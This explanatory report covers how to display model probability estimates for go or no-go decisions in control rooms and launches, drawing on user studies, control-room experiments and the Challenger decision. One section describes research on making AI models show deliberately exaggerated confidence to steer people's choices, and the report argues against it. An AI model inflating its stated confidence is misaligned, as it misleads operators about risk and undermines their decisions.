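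Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, tested a related choice with Daphne, an assistant that helps astronauts diagnose spacecraft faults. Josan explains in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* that messages from Earth are delayed on long missions, so crews will have to handle some emergencies without help from mission control. Each participant diagnosed simulated faults in two sessions, one with qualitative likelihoods for Daphne's diagnoses and the other with numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. In each session, half of the scenarios had a clear diagnosis and half had an uncertain one.

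Participants performed significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain. The numbers and justifications were particularly effective in those scenarios, where a confidence estimate matters most. But Dutta and colleagues introduced the two together, so the benefit could have come from either or both.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a user study with 286 participants, gives a reason to suspect that the justifications mattered. It compared several ways of explaining a model's output and found shortcomings in probability scores and benefits in counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The operator still needs the probability to compare the risk with the threshold, even though a figure of 18% doesn't show why the weather might break a rule.

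Designers also have to choose between "10%" and "1 in 10". Researchers have often recommended frequencies, such as "1 in 10", as easier to understand. Parmar cites an experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people making decisions from wind forecasts made more errors with "9 out of 10" than with "90%". A percentage therefore seems reasonable for a single coming event. Frequencies may work better for very small probabilities, because many people would find it easier to compare 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 2,000 than 0.01% with 0.05%, but the wind experiment doesn't settle this.

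### What the percentage refers to

A percentage is still ambiguous if the screen doesn't define the event. In *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis from Sweden, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) interviewed six paper-mill operators and observed a seventh at another plant. They then built a prototype screen that forecasts pulp brightness, and four operators tried it.

The prototype showed a confidence of 42%. Most of the four operators took this as the probability that the forecast would match the outcome, as Ljungberg and Kjellberg had intended. But brightness is continuous, so almost no forecast matches exactly. A 42% chance of being close could be excellent or useless, depending on whether "close" means within half a unit or within five.

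One operator commented that the number "alone doesn't say much", and the operators wanted to know whether the forecast was in an acceptable range for the target brightness. Ljungberg and Kjellberg responded by adding the desired outcome to the screen and explaining the confidence figure more fully. It would be simpler to replace the figure with the probability that the brightness will miss its target range, because that probability refers to a defined event and relates it to the operator's decision.

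### Intervals, shading and colour

The prototype also drew a blurred band around the forecast line to show the forecast's uncertainty. Several operators found this intuitive, but one said he did not understand "what the colors around the curve mean", and another preferred to have both the graph and the percentage. Answers from only four people can reveal a problem but not how common it is.

A blurred band has no edge, so the operator can't tell how often the outcome should fall inside it. A display of forecast wind at the launch pad could instead use a band with clear edges, labeled "90% of outcomes", and a line at the 37-knot limit to show how close the forecast comes to it. The operator still couldn't read the chance of exceeding 37 knots from the band and line, so the screen should also show that number.

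Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Uncertainty*, compared continuous shading with a simple mark showing whether uncertainty was present. The 37 general participants and 10 experts in neurology and neuroimaging looked at predictions of how Alzheimer's disease would progress. Continuous shading made the predictions seem more reliable and helped people recognise the model's limitations. The simple mark increased their immediate confidence.

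This is a clinical study of predictions whose outcomes may take years to appear, so it is only indirect evidence for a control room. It still gives a reason not to colour estimates green below the threshold and red above it. With a threshold of 25%, estimates of 2% and 24% would both be green, although a small change in the weather could reverse the decision at 24%.

*Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* describes a web experiment in which 230 pilots made better route decisions with graphical displays of icing than with the existing text reports. The displays showed where the ice was and how severe it was, but not how certain that information was. The result therefore supports showing the weather on a map, but not any particular way of drawing uncertainty.

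### Trends and lists of outcomes

Operators often judge a reading by its recent history. The operator Ljungberg and Kjellberg observed used trend lines to check whether an extreme value was unusual. Parmar's test phase offers some further support. The students made four decisions as each storm developed. They did best on the first, just after seeing a loop of recent radar images, and worse on the later ones, for which they saw no new loop. The lack of a new loop is only one possible cause, because they also had no feedback until the storm was over and the later decisions may have been harder.

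A trend in the estimate itself is easier to misread. Suppose the estimated probability of a violation rose from 10% at 07:00 to 18% at 10:00. If the model makes full use of its data, later estimates should average 18%, as in the earlier example of waiting for a forecast. An operator who extends the trend and expects 26% at 13:00 counts the same evidence twice. If estimates regularly keep moving in the same direction, the model is reacting too slowly and its developers should correct it.

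The screen can show trends in measurements, such as wind and cloud height, more prominently than the trend in the probability. A change in the probability still helps the operator find out what caused it.

When several faults could have occurred, a list of possible causes is more useful than a single answer. Suppose a pump alarm has three possible causes, with probabilities of 55% for a faulty sensor, 30% for a blocked filter and 15% for a leak. A screen that showed only the most likely cause would hide the leak, which may be the only one that should stop the operation. The list should include the probabilities so the operator can compare the 15% with the threshold for a leak. This advice follows from how thresholds work and still needs testing with operators.

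### What stays in view

A screen that always showed every detail would be hard to use. For *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed five operators in a paper-mill control room. The operators wanted brief, direct messages from an AI system and did not want to spend much time on it. Ljungberg and Kjellberg kept the forecast, its confidence and the main inputs in view, and showed an explanation of the confidence figure when the operator held the pointer over an icon.

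More detail can also encourage people to take risks. Parmar cites a study by Beringer and Ball in which pilots with sharper radar images spent longer looking at them and were more likely to continue in worsening weather, because they believed they could fly around or between the storms. The sharper image showed in more detail where the rain had been, but the pilots still had to predict its movement.

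The display should always show what the operator needs to interpret the number correctly, including the event, the threshold and the age of the data, because someone who misunderstands the number may not realise that they need to ask. Reasons and detailed history can appear on request. Neither of the mill studies compared showing information constantly with showing it on request, so this division rests on judgement.

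The operator may also be looking elsewhere when something important changes. For the icing system, Bragg and colleagues proposed a strip across the pilot's forward view that appears suddenly when ice becomes a problem. A control-room screen could use a similar signal when the estimate crosses the threshold or becomes invalid. The signal should not flash at every small change, or staff will learn to ignore it.

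The mill operators also liked being able to change an input and see how the forecast responded, and Ljungberg and Kjellberg added this "what-if" function to their design guidelines. It can show which inputs the model depends on, but an operator may enter a combination outside the tested range, so the software should apply the same validity checks as for a real estimate. The function can also mislead because the model may have learned correlations rather than causes. If staff usually add more bleach when the pulp is dark, a model trained on their records might predict darker pulp when the operator enters a higher dose.

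### With or without a past record

In their first interviews, Ljungberg and Kjellberg asked operators whether they wanted to see how accurate the model had been. One said that without that record he would take the predictions "with a pinch of salt". Another thought the record would give a false sense of security, because conditions in the mill always change. When four operators later tried the prototype, all valued the record highly, and most regarded it as the main basis for trusting the model.

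A good overall record can hide poor results on days like today, so Ljungberg and Kjellberg decided that the record should cover only predictions made under similar conditions. This helps only if there are enough similar cases. Narrowing the comparison from all summer days to summer afternoons with a sea breeze and a particular wind direction may leave the team with four cases, and even a perfect result on four cases is weak evidence. The screen should therefore show the number of cases as well as the percentage.

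The display should also show outcomes, not praise for the model. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, asked 41 students to look for targets in simulated radar images that stayed on the screen for one second. An aid then displayed its confidence that a target was present, as 25%, 50% or 75% on a coloured bar. These percentages matched how often a target was present. Some students had read that the aid was highly advanced and had superior test scores, and others that it was obsolete.

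Describing the aid as "advanced" made no significant difference when the images were clear. When the images were poor and the aid's estimate was 50%, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images on average, compared with 12.8 for the other students. They also reported a target in 68% of the images that had none, compared with 58% for the others. The chance of a target was the same for both groups, so the description led people to treat the same 50% as stronger evidence.

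Ljungberg and Kjellberg collected the four operators' opinions but did not measure whether anyone ran the mill better, so the operators' enthusiasm for the record is weaker evidence than a change in their decisions would be. On a scale from −2 to 2, the operators gave the prototype an average of 0.9 for usefulness and 0.67 for clarity and trustworthiness, and one of the four rated it negatively throughout. Another operator said he would find it hard to trust a system that relied on the mill's sensors because the mill rarely calibrates them, a problem that no display can solve.

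### A screen for one call

Suppose a launch team has to decide at 10:00 whether to start fuelling a rocket that can launch only at 14:00. With the costs from the earlier example, the threshold is 25%. The screen could show six items.

| Item | What the screen shows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Event and horizon | Weather breaks a launch rule at 14:00 today, 4 hours from now | Mill operators' comments; exact wording is a judgement |
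| Estimate | 18% | Experiments with pilots and students |
| Threshold | No-go above 25% | Judgement, with some support from mill operators |
| Age of the data | Radar 6 minutes; weather balloon 2 hours 50 minutes | Research on pilots using radar; display format is a judgement |
| Record in similar cases | Weather broke a rule on 10 of 54 summer days with estimates of 15–21% | Mill operators' opinions; effect on decisions untested |
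| Validity | All inputs within the tested range | Judgement, based on failures outside tested ranges |

The event is defined at a single moment because this rocket has only one possible launch time. For a rocket that could launch at any time in a 90-minute window, the screen should give the chance that bad weather will last the whole window, since only that would force a scrub.

Showing the threshold makes the estimate easier to use, but it also makes the screen close to a command display, because operators can immediately see that an estimate of 18% is below a threshold of 25%. Leaving the threshold out would be worse, since operators would have to remember it or make up their own during the countdown. The screen should show both numbers in a neutral colour without the word "GO". The threshold covers only the weather forecast, so the team still has to check the hard limits and everything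 else that could stop the launch.

The screen shows the age of the data because people easily mistake old data for current data. According to Parmar, radar images in light aircraft can be 14 minutes old, and pilots typically treat them as live. A storm moving at 30 knots covers 7 nautical miles in that time, more than a third of the 20 miles that pilots should keep clear. The screen lists the radar and the balloon separately because a single "last updated" time would show 6 minutes and omit the balloon's age.

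The record agrees well with the estimate, since 10 violations in 54 days is 19%. But with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 31%, so the record can't confirm that the risk is below 25%. A team that sees only "19%" might think it has independent proof. The record also has to include days when nobody tried to launch.

When the estimate is valid, the display shows this in plain text, because a large green tick could increase confidence in the estimate without adding any evidence. If an input leaves the tested range, the display replaces the percentage, such as 18%, with the message "no valid estimate". The operator can open the reasons for the estimate, its earlier values and the what-if function with one click.

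None of these experiments tested the six items together. A launch team could test them together by replaying archived countdowns to its own staff, showing some the new screen and others the old one, and comparing their calls with the recorded weather. Some replays should contain wrong estimates, because in the icing experiment the command display did more harm only when the aid was wrong.

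## How people act on calibrated and miscalibrated confidence

A calibrated, clearly displayed probability improves a go or no-go decision only if people act on it. Most experiments on how people respond to a model's confidence use online volunteers doing short, simple tasks, and a few use students in a simulated control room, so the results may not hold for trained operators.

### Whether calibration changes decisions

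For *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one task, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. For each of 20 forecasts of the chance of rain, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel, then learned whether it had rained. In the other task, 175 people played loan officers and could earn or lose up to 10 cents on each decision. Everyone also rated their trust in the model.

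The researchers compared five versions of the predictions, with 30 people per version in the rain task and 35 in the loan task:

- a neural network's original probabilities;
- the same probabilities after recalibration with isotonic regression;
- the recalibrated probabilities with a further correction for how people weigh probabilities;
- the original probabilities with only that correction;
- the recalibrated and corrected probabilities paired with random outcomes, as a control.

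In the rain task, recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions matched the predictions hardly any better. In the loan task, their decisions matched the predictions slightly less well after recalibration.

This is less surprising given how Nizri and colleagues measured the match. They correlated each person's ratings with the predictions, and isotonic regression never reverses the order of two predictions. Someone who becomes more likely to cancel as the chance of rain rises will therefore score much the same with the original or recalibrated predictions. The rain task also assigned no losses to wrong decisions, so no threshold for cancelling could be derived, and the task couldn't be used to test whether recalibration moves estimates to the correct side of that threshold.

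The further correction comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A stated probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, a value that earlier researchers had fitted to US survey answers. With this value, 90% feels like 79%, and 10% feels like 17%. The correction approximately reverses the formula, so the displayed number feels like the true one. It turns 80% into about 94%, and 10% into about 4.5%.

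Decisions correlated most strongly with the predictions when the researchers combined recalibration with this correction. The improvement was significant against every other version, except for the original probabilities with the correction in the loan task. But a stronger correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Someone who always cancels above 25% and never below it is perfectly consistent, but their correlation is imperfect because their ratings jump at 25%. The correction also spreads the probabilities further apart, which can raise the correlation even if people respond no more consistently.

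It would also cause errors in a control room. A 28% chance of breaking a launch rule would appear as 23%, so a team with a threshold of 25% would go ahead when it should stand down. The designers could also lower the displayed threshold to about 19%, but anyone who used the displayed probability to calculate expected costs would still get the wrong answer. A collision probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear as about 1 in 430,000.

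### Learning a model's bias

People who use a biased model often enough may learn to correct for it. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour an AI said had the most dots and how confident it was. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

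The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed from version to version.

| AI's confidence | Best rule for accepting its answer | Volunteers' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
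| Underconfident | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, volunteers accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten. The reversed AI was much harder to learn, because it was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. With that version, 44% of volunteers failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% with the other versions.

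Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a log-odds model. It assumes that a person converts the AI's stated confidence c into their own estimate v of the chance that the AI is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = a × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b.

This has the same form as Platt scaling, but the person does it mentally. The shift b is their baseline trust in the AI, and the multiplier a is how strongly they respond to its confidence. If a is zero, they ignore the confidence, and if a is negative, they trust the AI less when its confidence is higher.

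After each round, the model compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. It adds a fraction of the difference to b. It also multiplies the difference by the log-odds of c and adds a fraction of the result to a.

Suppose a volunteer with the overconfident AI starts with the typical values a = 0.5 and b = 0.62. When the AI states 90% confidence in an answer, the volunteer gives it an 85% chance of being right. If the answer is wrong, the difference is −0.85. At the average learning rates for this version, b then falls to 0.23 and a to 0.41, so the volunteer gives the next answer stated at 90% only a 75% chance of being right.

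By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 on average and a had risen to about 2.8. Volunteers now expected an answer stated at 60% confidence to be right 32% of the time, down from 69%, and an answer stated at 90% to be right 99% of the time, up from 85%. They had learned which confidence levels to believe rather than just becoming more sceptical. With the reversed AI, the volunteers who failed to learn ended with a value of a close to zero, which means they ignored the stated confidence when they should have inverted it.

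The volunteers' task was easier than learning to correct a real model, because they only had to find the confidence level that separated mostly wrong answers from mostly right ones. Under Li and Steyvers's settings, the overconfident AI was right less than 5% of the time when it stated 60% confidence, and more than 99% of the time when it stated 90%. The standard AI wasn't calibrated either, since it was right more than 99% of the time when it stated 70%. Learning that events a model rates at 20% happen 35% of the time would take many more cases, because each outcome provides much less information.

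### When outcomes are rare, late or hidden

The volunteers got 50 immediate outcomes in about nine minutes, and forecasters get an outcome every day. At the rate of launches from Cape Canaveral's range between 1988 and 2002, 50 launches would take nearly two years, and accidents are far rarer than launches.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of losing the vehicle at 1 in 10,000 when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The team would have a 95% chance of seeing no accident in 50 go calls. Under Li and Steyvers's learning rule, each safe outcome slightly increases trust in the model, so experience would usually make the team more confident in an estimate that is ten times too low.

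Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would probably make learning harder. With a delay, the operator has to remember what the model predicted and connect it with a later outcome. After a no-go call, such as a satellite manoeuvre, the operator may never find out whether the prediction was right. Li and Steyvers also acknowledge that their volunteers couldn't form an independent judgement, whereas operators often can.

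A team could make up for some of this by training on archived cases. Staff would see the estimate, choose go or no-go, and immediately learn what happened. The training would need more bad outcomes than normal operations produce, and trainers should tell staff this, or they may come to expect too many accidents.

Recalibrating the model is still more reliable than expecting each person to learn its bias, but developers have to tell staff when they recalibrate. Suppose staff have learned to treat the model's 15% as 35%, and developers correct the model so that it shows 35%. If staff keep applying the same shift in log-odds, they will treat the corrected figure as 62%.

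### Underconfident models and overconfident people

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to ignore correct advice from an AI that understated its confidence. This significantly reduced how much the AI improved their accuracy. In one comparison, overconfidence had no significant direct effect on accuracy. A direct effect excludes any harm from people following more wrong answers, so this result doesn't show that overconfidence is harmless.

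People also compare the model's confidence with their own. Suppose an operator is 90% sure of her judgement but is right only 60% of the time in such cases. If a calibrated model disagrees with 75% confidence, she will probably overrule it when she should follow it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, ran three studies on this problem. They examined how self-confidence that matches accuracy relates to appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. They then tested three ways to calibrate people's self-confidence and found that doing so in AI-assisted decisions had both benefits and limitations.

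Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied how self-confidence affected 27 people solving visual puzzles with an AI's help. The participants knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They solved 37% of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answers, far below the AI's past accuracy. For each extra point of self-confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower. An explanation of the AI's answer then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

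### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people give a model's advice too little weight, designers could make the model appear more confident than it is. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used thousands of interactions to train a model of how people use AI advice, then used that model to choose what confidence to display. Exaggerated confidence improved people's final answers in four tasks with images, text and tables, involving hundreds of participants. They found that this could help even when the original AI was well calibrated, though they call the work "an initial exploration".

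If people give the AI's log-odds half the weight they deserve, they treat a calibrated 80% (odds of 4 to 1) as 67% (2 to 1). If the screen shows 94% (16 to 1) instead, they treat it as 80%, which is correct. The argument for inflating the number this way is that its purpose is to produce a good decision, and an accurate number that people misread doesn't do that.

But the method only works if people keep discounting the AI in the same way. Li and Steyvers's volunteers changed how they interpreted confidence within 50 rounds. If operators learned to take 94% at face value, they would treat evidence of 4 to 1 as 16 to 1. People in the same room may also discount the AI by different amounts, so no single exaggeration would suit them all.

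An operator can make more correct decisions and still incur greater losses. Suppose a model's exaggerated confidence persuades her to proceed in 20 cases where she would otherwise have stood down. Proceeding is safe in 16 of them and dangerous in four, so she makes 12 more correct decisions overall. If each needless stand-down counts as a loss of 1 unit and each missed danger as a loss of 10, she avoids 16 units of loss but incurs 40.

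Staff also can't compare an exaggerated probability with a threshold derived from costs, and if they discovered the exaggeration, they would have reason to doubt the other numbers on the screen. Showing the calibrated probability beside the threshold avoids these problems, because the operator doesn't have to judge how much weight to give 18%.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it against other evidence. In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people ten difficult visual puzzles each, and the AI was right on six of them. People without the AI solved about 25%, while those with it solved 54–61%. People who also saw probabilities, explanations or a heat map of the relevant parts of the image did not do significantly better than those who saw only the AI's answer.

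When the AI was wrong, people who saw its probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a written explanation from a language model. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The puzzles were also hard enough that people usually got them wrong without the AI, so automation bias doesn't explain all of the errors.

Written explanations worked much better in a third experiment, in which 80 people answered logic questions from a US law school admission test. With an explanation from a language model, they got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for the AI's answer alone and 47% for its answer with probabilities. Even so, they corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. The explanations probably helped because people can check a verbal argument step by step. Similarly, a plant operator could use a flow reading to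 check a claim that a valve is stuck, but can't check an estimate of 18% by looking at a gauge.

Confidence estimates can also be least useful when an operator and an AI disagree, which is when the operator most needs them. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players competing in teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer before seeing the answers, confidence and explanations of two AI teammates. When the team and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted who was right little better than chance.

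An overall calibration test can miss this problem, so developers should also test the model separately on cases where operators disagreed with it.

The players rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time, and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one 1.7% of the time. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A second model's agreement may be similarly misleading in a control room, especially if both models were trained on the same records.

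### Decision support in a simulated plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) came closer to real operating conditions in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. Their 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, handled three equipment failures in a simulated formaldehyde plant. All had written procedures on a screen, and 25 also had an AI system that diagnosed faults and recommended actions. In one failure, it recommended switching the nitrogen supply to manual control and setting the flow to 5.6 cubic metres per hour. The AI system was therefore a command display, so the experiment is evidence about recommendations rather than confidence estimates.

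People with the AI responded significantly faster in the first two failures. The difference was not significant in the third, which required participants to call a supervisor and control the reactor's temperature while a colleague made repairs.

The researchers measured awareness of the plant with questions during the work and a questionnaire after each failure. The group with the AI showed significantly lower awareness on the questions during the work, particularly in monitoring the plant, but the questionnaire showed no significant difference between the groups. The answers given during the work are probably better evidence, because people who have lost track of a plant may not realise it afterwards.

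According to the paper's abstract, the AI also reduced mental workload, but the results only partly support this. Frustration was significantly lower with the AI, but the other five parts of the workload questionnaire and the overall score were not. Heart rates were somewhat lower, but the difference was only borderline significant.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, appear to analyse the same experiment, so their paper isn't independent confirmation. They report greater awareness with the AI in their abstract but less in their results. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked more at its recommendations than at the written procedures. They also opened fewer detailed views of the plant.

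Mietkiewicz and colleagues plausibly suggest that people relied too much on the AI. However, Abbas and colleagues found that people who acknowledged the AI's recommendations more often had higher awareness, so following advice may not by itself lower awareness. The experiment doesn't show whether lower awareness would cause an accident, because following the AI's advice led back to normal operation. A better test would include advice that stayed wrong and measure how long people took to notice.

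Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using such a system mainly when operators don't have time for the ordinary procedures. Most go or no-go decisions leave time for those procedures, so the loss of awareness matters more than the gain in speed.

### Repeated false alarms

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) write in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* that US investigators identified false alarms as one of the problems after the 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery. Their experiment used the same simulated formaldehyde plant, with 92 volunteers and 80 alarms, some irrelevant. The volunteers were split into four groups with different combinations of alarm displays and procedures. The paper reports how people rated the displays and procedures but leaves the effects on performance for later analysis, so it doesn't show how repeated false alarms change what operators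 do.

The trivia tournament offers an indirect comparison. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer without permission, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. The team could mute it for the rest of the game. One team muted its AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ". Gor and colleagues found that an AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team muted it. Muting improved the scores of eight of the nine teams, although 73% of the decisions to mute came later than would have been best.

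The same habit could be dangerous in a control room. The trivia teams gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost at most 5 for a wrong one, so an AI that was usually wrong was rarely worth keeping. But ignoring a real alarm for a serious accident can do far more harm than responding to a false one. If it does 99 times as much harm, the cost formula given earlier implies that operators should respond whenever more than 1% of alarms are real.

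An alarm system that is working as intended can still produce long runs of false alarms. If 5% of its alarms are real, there is a 36% chance that the next 20 will all be false. Operators who judged the system by those 20 alarms might mute it.

Showing a confidence estimate with each alarm might help keep staff responding, but researchers still need to test whether it does. If each alarm shows a 5% probability, staff can expect most of them to be false. If staff can't keep up even with calibrated alarms, the remedies are a model with better discrimination or a quicker first response, such as checking a second sensor.

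### Trust as a measure

Many studies ask people how much they trust a model, but people's answers can differ from their behavior. In Nizri and colleagues' experiment, trust ratings were about the same for every version except the one with random outcomes, although people's decisions followed some versions more closely than others. Cohen and colleagues found no significant difference in trust on the logic questions, although explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over the AI's answer alone. Abbas and colleagues describe a participant in the simulated plant who didn't follow the AI's advice and failed the task, but gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who followed it and succeeded.

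Measuring behaviour is better, but counting how often people follow a model doesn't show whether they should have. Researchers need to count separately how often people follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong, and weigh the errors by how serious their consequences are. An operator who overrides the model's "go" recommendation in ten safe cases and one dangerous case may have made good decisions if the danger was serious enough.

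In the position paper *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that even this approach has a limited scope. Matching trust to a model's reliability assumes that the options, possible outcomes and goals are known, and that someone can tell which answer was correct. They argue that many real decisions don't meet these conditions. People facing uncertainty can also wait, look for more information or ask someone else instead of following or rejecting a model's advice.

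Their objection has more force in new conditions than for a routine launch-weather call, where the team has defined the event and the possible losses and can later check the weather. During Columbia's flight, managers could accept or reject the engineers' analysis, but they could also have asked for pictures of the wing. An experiment that allows only "follow" or "override" can't test whether people recognise when they need more information, so a realistic test of go or no-go decisions should include the option to hold.

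## Making and recording the call

A team that holds for more information still has to say go or no-go in the end. It can settle most of the awkward questions earlier, when nobody is waiting for an answer. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Agree on the event, the threshold, the hard limits and the default for when there is no valid estimate.
2. Name the person who makes the call and the positions that can veto a go.
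3. Where time allows, have each position write down its own view before it sees the estimate.
4. Show the estimate, let people change their minds, and poll every position.
5. Make the call at the set moment.
6. Log the estimate, the call, any override and, later, the outcome.

The evidence covers individual steps rather than the whole sequence, and some steps rest on reasoning alone.

### Rules agreed in advance

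The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) advises decision-makers and analysts to agree before the analysis begins on how they will use the results. A cautious upper limit on a risk requires different work from a best estimate, and confusing the two causes errors. If analysts report an upper limit of 30% when their best estimate is 15%, a launch team that compares the 30% with its threshold of 25% will stand down unnecessarily.

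A threshold is also easy to move once the estimate is on the screen. A launch director who sees 28% can think of reasons why the threshold should have been 30%. If the consequences of a wrong call have changed, the team can recalculate the threshold, but it should do so before the next countdown. It should also make any changes to hard limits before then.

### Views before the estimate

If a weather officer says 20% after seeing the model's 18%, the launch director can't tell whether she has two pieces of evidence or one. If the officer wrote down 20% before seeing the model's estimate, the agreement means more, though not much more if both relied on the same radar.

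Some experimental evidence supports this step. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's advice, for example by making their own decision first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, so control-room staff may skip the step unless the procedure requires it. The step makes no sense when the team has only seconds to decide.

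### Polls and vetoes

In a poll, each position answers aloud for its own area, and the person who makes the call speaks last so that nobody has to contradict them. "Don't know" counts as no-go. Before the 1987 Atlas-Centaur launch, the meteorologist said he was go if the others were. Under these rules, he would have had to choose either go or no-go.

A go/no-go poll differs from a vote because each person reports on a different system. If the propulsion engineer has evidence of a leak, ten go calls from people responsible for other systems give the director no information about it. Some positions therefore need a veto, but each added veto raises the chance of wrongly stopping the operation. If twelve positions can each stop it, and each wrongly does so on 2% of days when it would be safe to proceed, the team loses 1 − 0.98¹², or 22%, of those days (assuming the errors are independent). Limiting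 each veto to its holder's own area reduces this loss, and people can still raise other concerns for the director to weigh.

### The log

People remember a forecast differently once they know the outcome, so they have to log it beforehand. For the fuelling decision in the earlier example, the log entry might read as follows.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Weather breaks a launch rule at 14:00 |
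| Estimate | 18%, valid, with the model version and the age of its data |
| Threshold | 25% |
| Views before the estimate | Weather officer 40%, launch director 20% |
| Poll | Weather no-go, all others go |
| Call | No-go at 10:04, overriding the estimate |
| Reason | Sea breeze arriving early at a coastal station that the model doesn't use |
| Outcome | No rule broken at 14:00 |

This override lost the team a launch day, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether overriding was sensible, and 40 outcomes are better evidence. Suppose staff overrode a go estimate on 40 days, and the weather broke a rule on 16 of them. Going ahead on all 40 days would have lost 4 × 16 = 64 units, and standing down lost 40, so the overrides reduced the loss by 24. If the weather had broken a rule on only six of those days, going ahead would have lost 24, and the overrides would have increased the loss by 16.

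### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the gap between the segments there, but rubber is slower to spring back into a gap when it is cold.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, reconstructed the previous evening in its 1986 report. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. They expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C). NASA managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, since gas had leaked past an O-ring both on that flight and on one at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a short break, and during it one of them told the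 head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the advice over their engineers' objections.

One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, testified that they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Normally, the people who wanted to launch had to prove it was safe. The evidence couldn't prove either claim, so the decision was going to go against whichever side had the burden of proof.

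The evidence was stronger than it looked that night, because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. The Commission later included the flights without damage.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 65°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about one time in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the Commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used data available before the launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was about 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

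That 13% is an extrapolation to 22 degrees below the coldest flight, and it is as uncertain as Crater's estimate for a large piece of foam. But the shuttle was still on the pad, and NASA had good reason to wait for a warmer day whether or not the estimate was valid. A 13% risk is far above any reasonable threshold for losing a crew, and if the estimate was invalid, the team had no evidence about O-rings at that temperature.

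The procedure failed in other ways too. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad and said it could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly, but NASA's managers didn't treat this as a no-go. Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, but its booster manager then waived the constraint for every flight. The officials who gave the final go didn't know about these waivers, Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continuing objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. If they had received a log with the poll, they would have seen the no-go, its reversal and the names of those who still disagreed.

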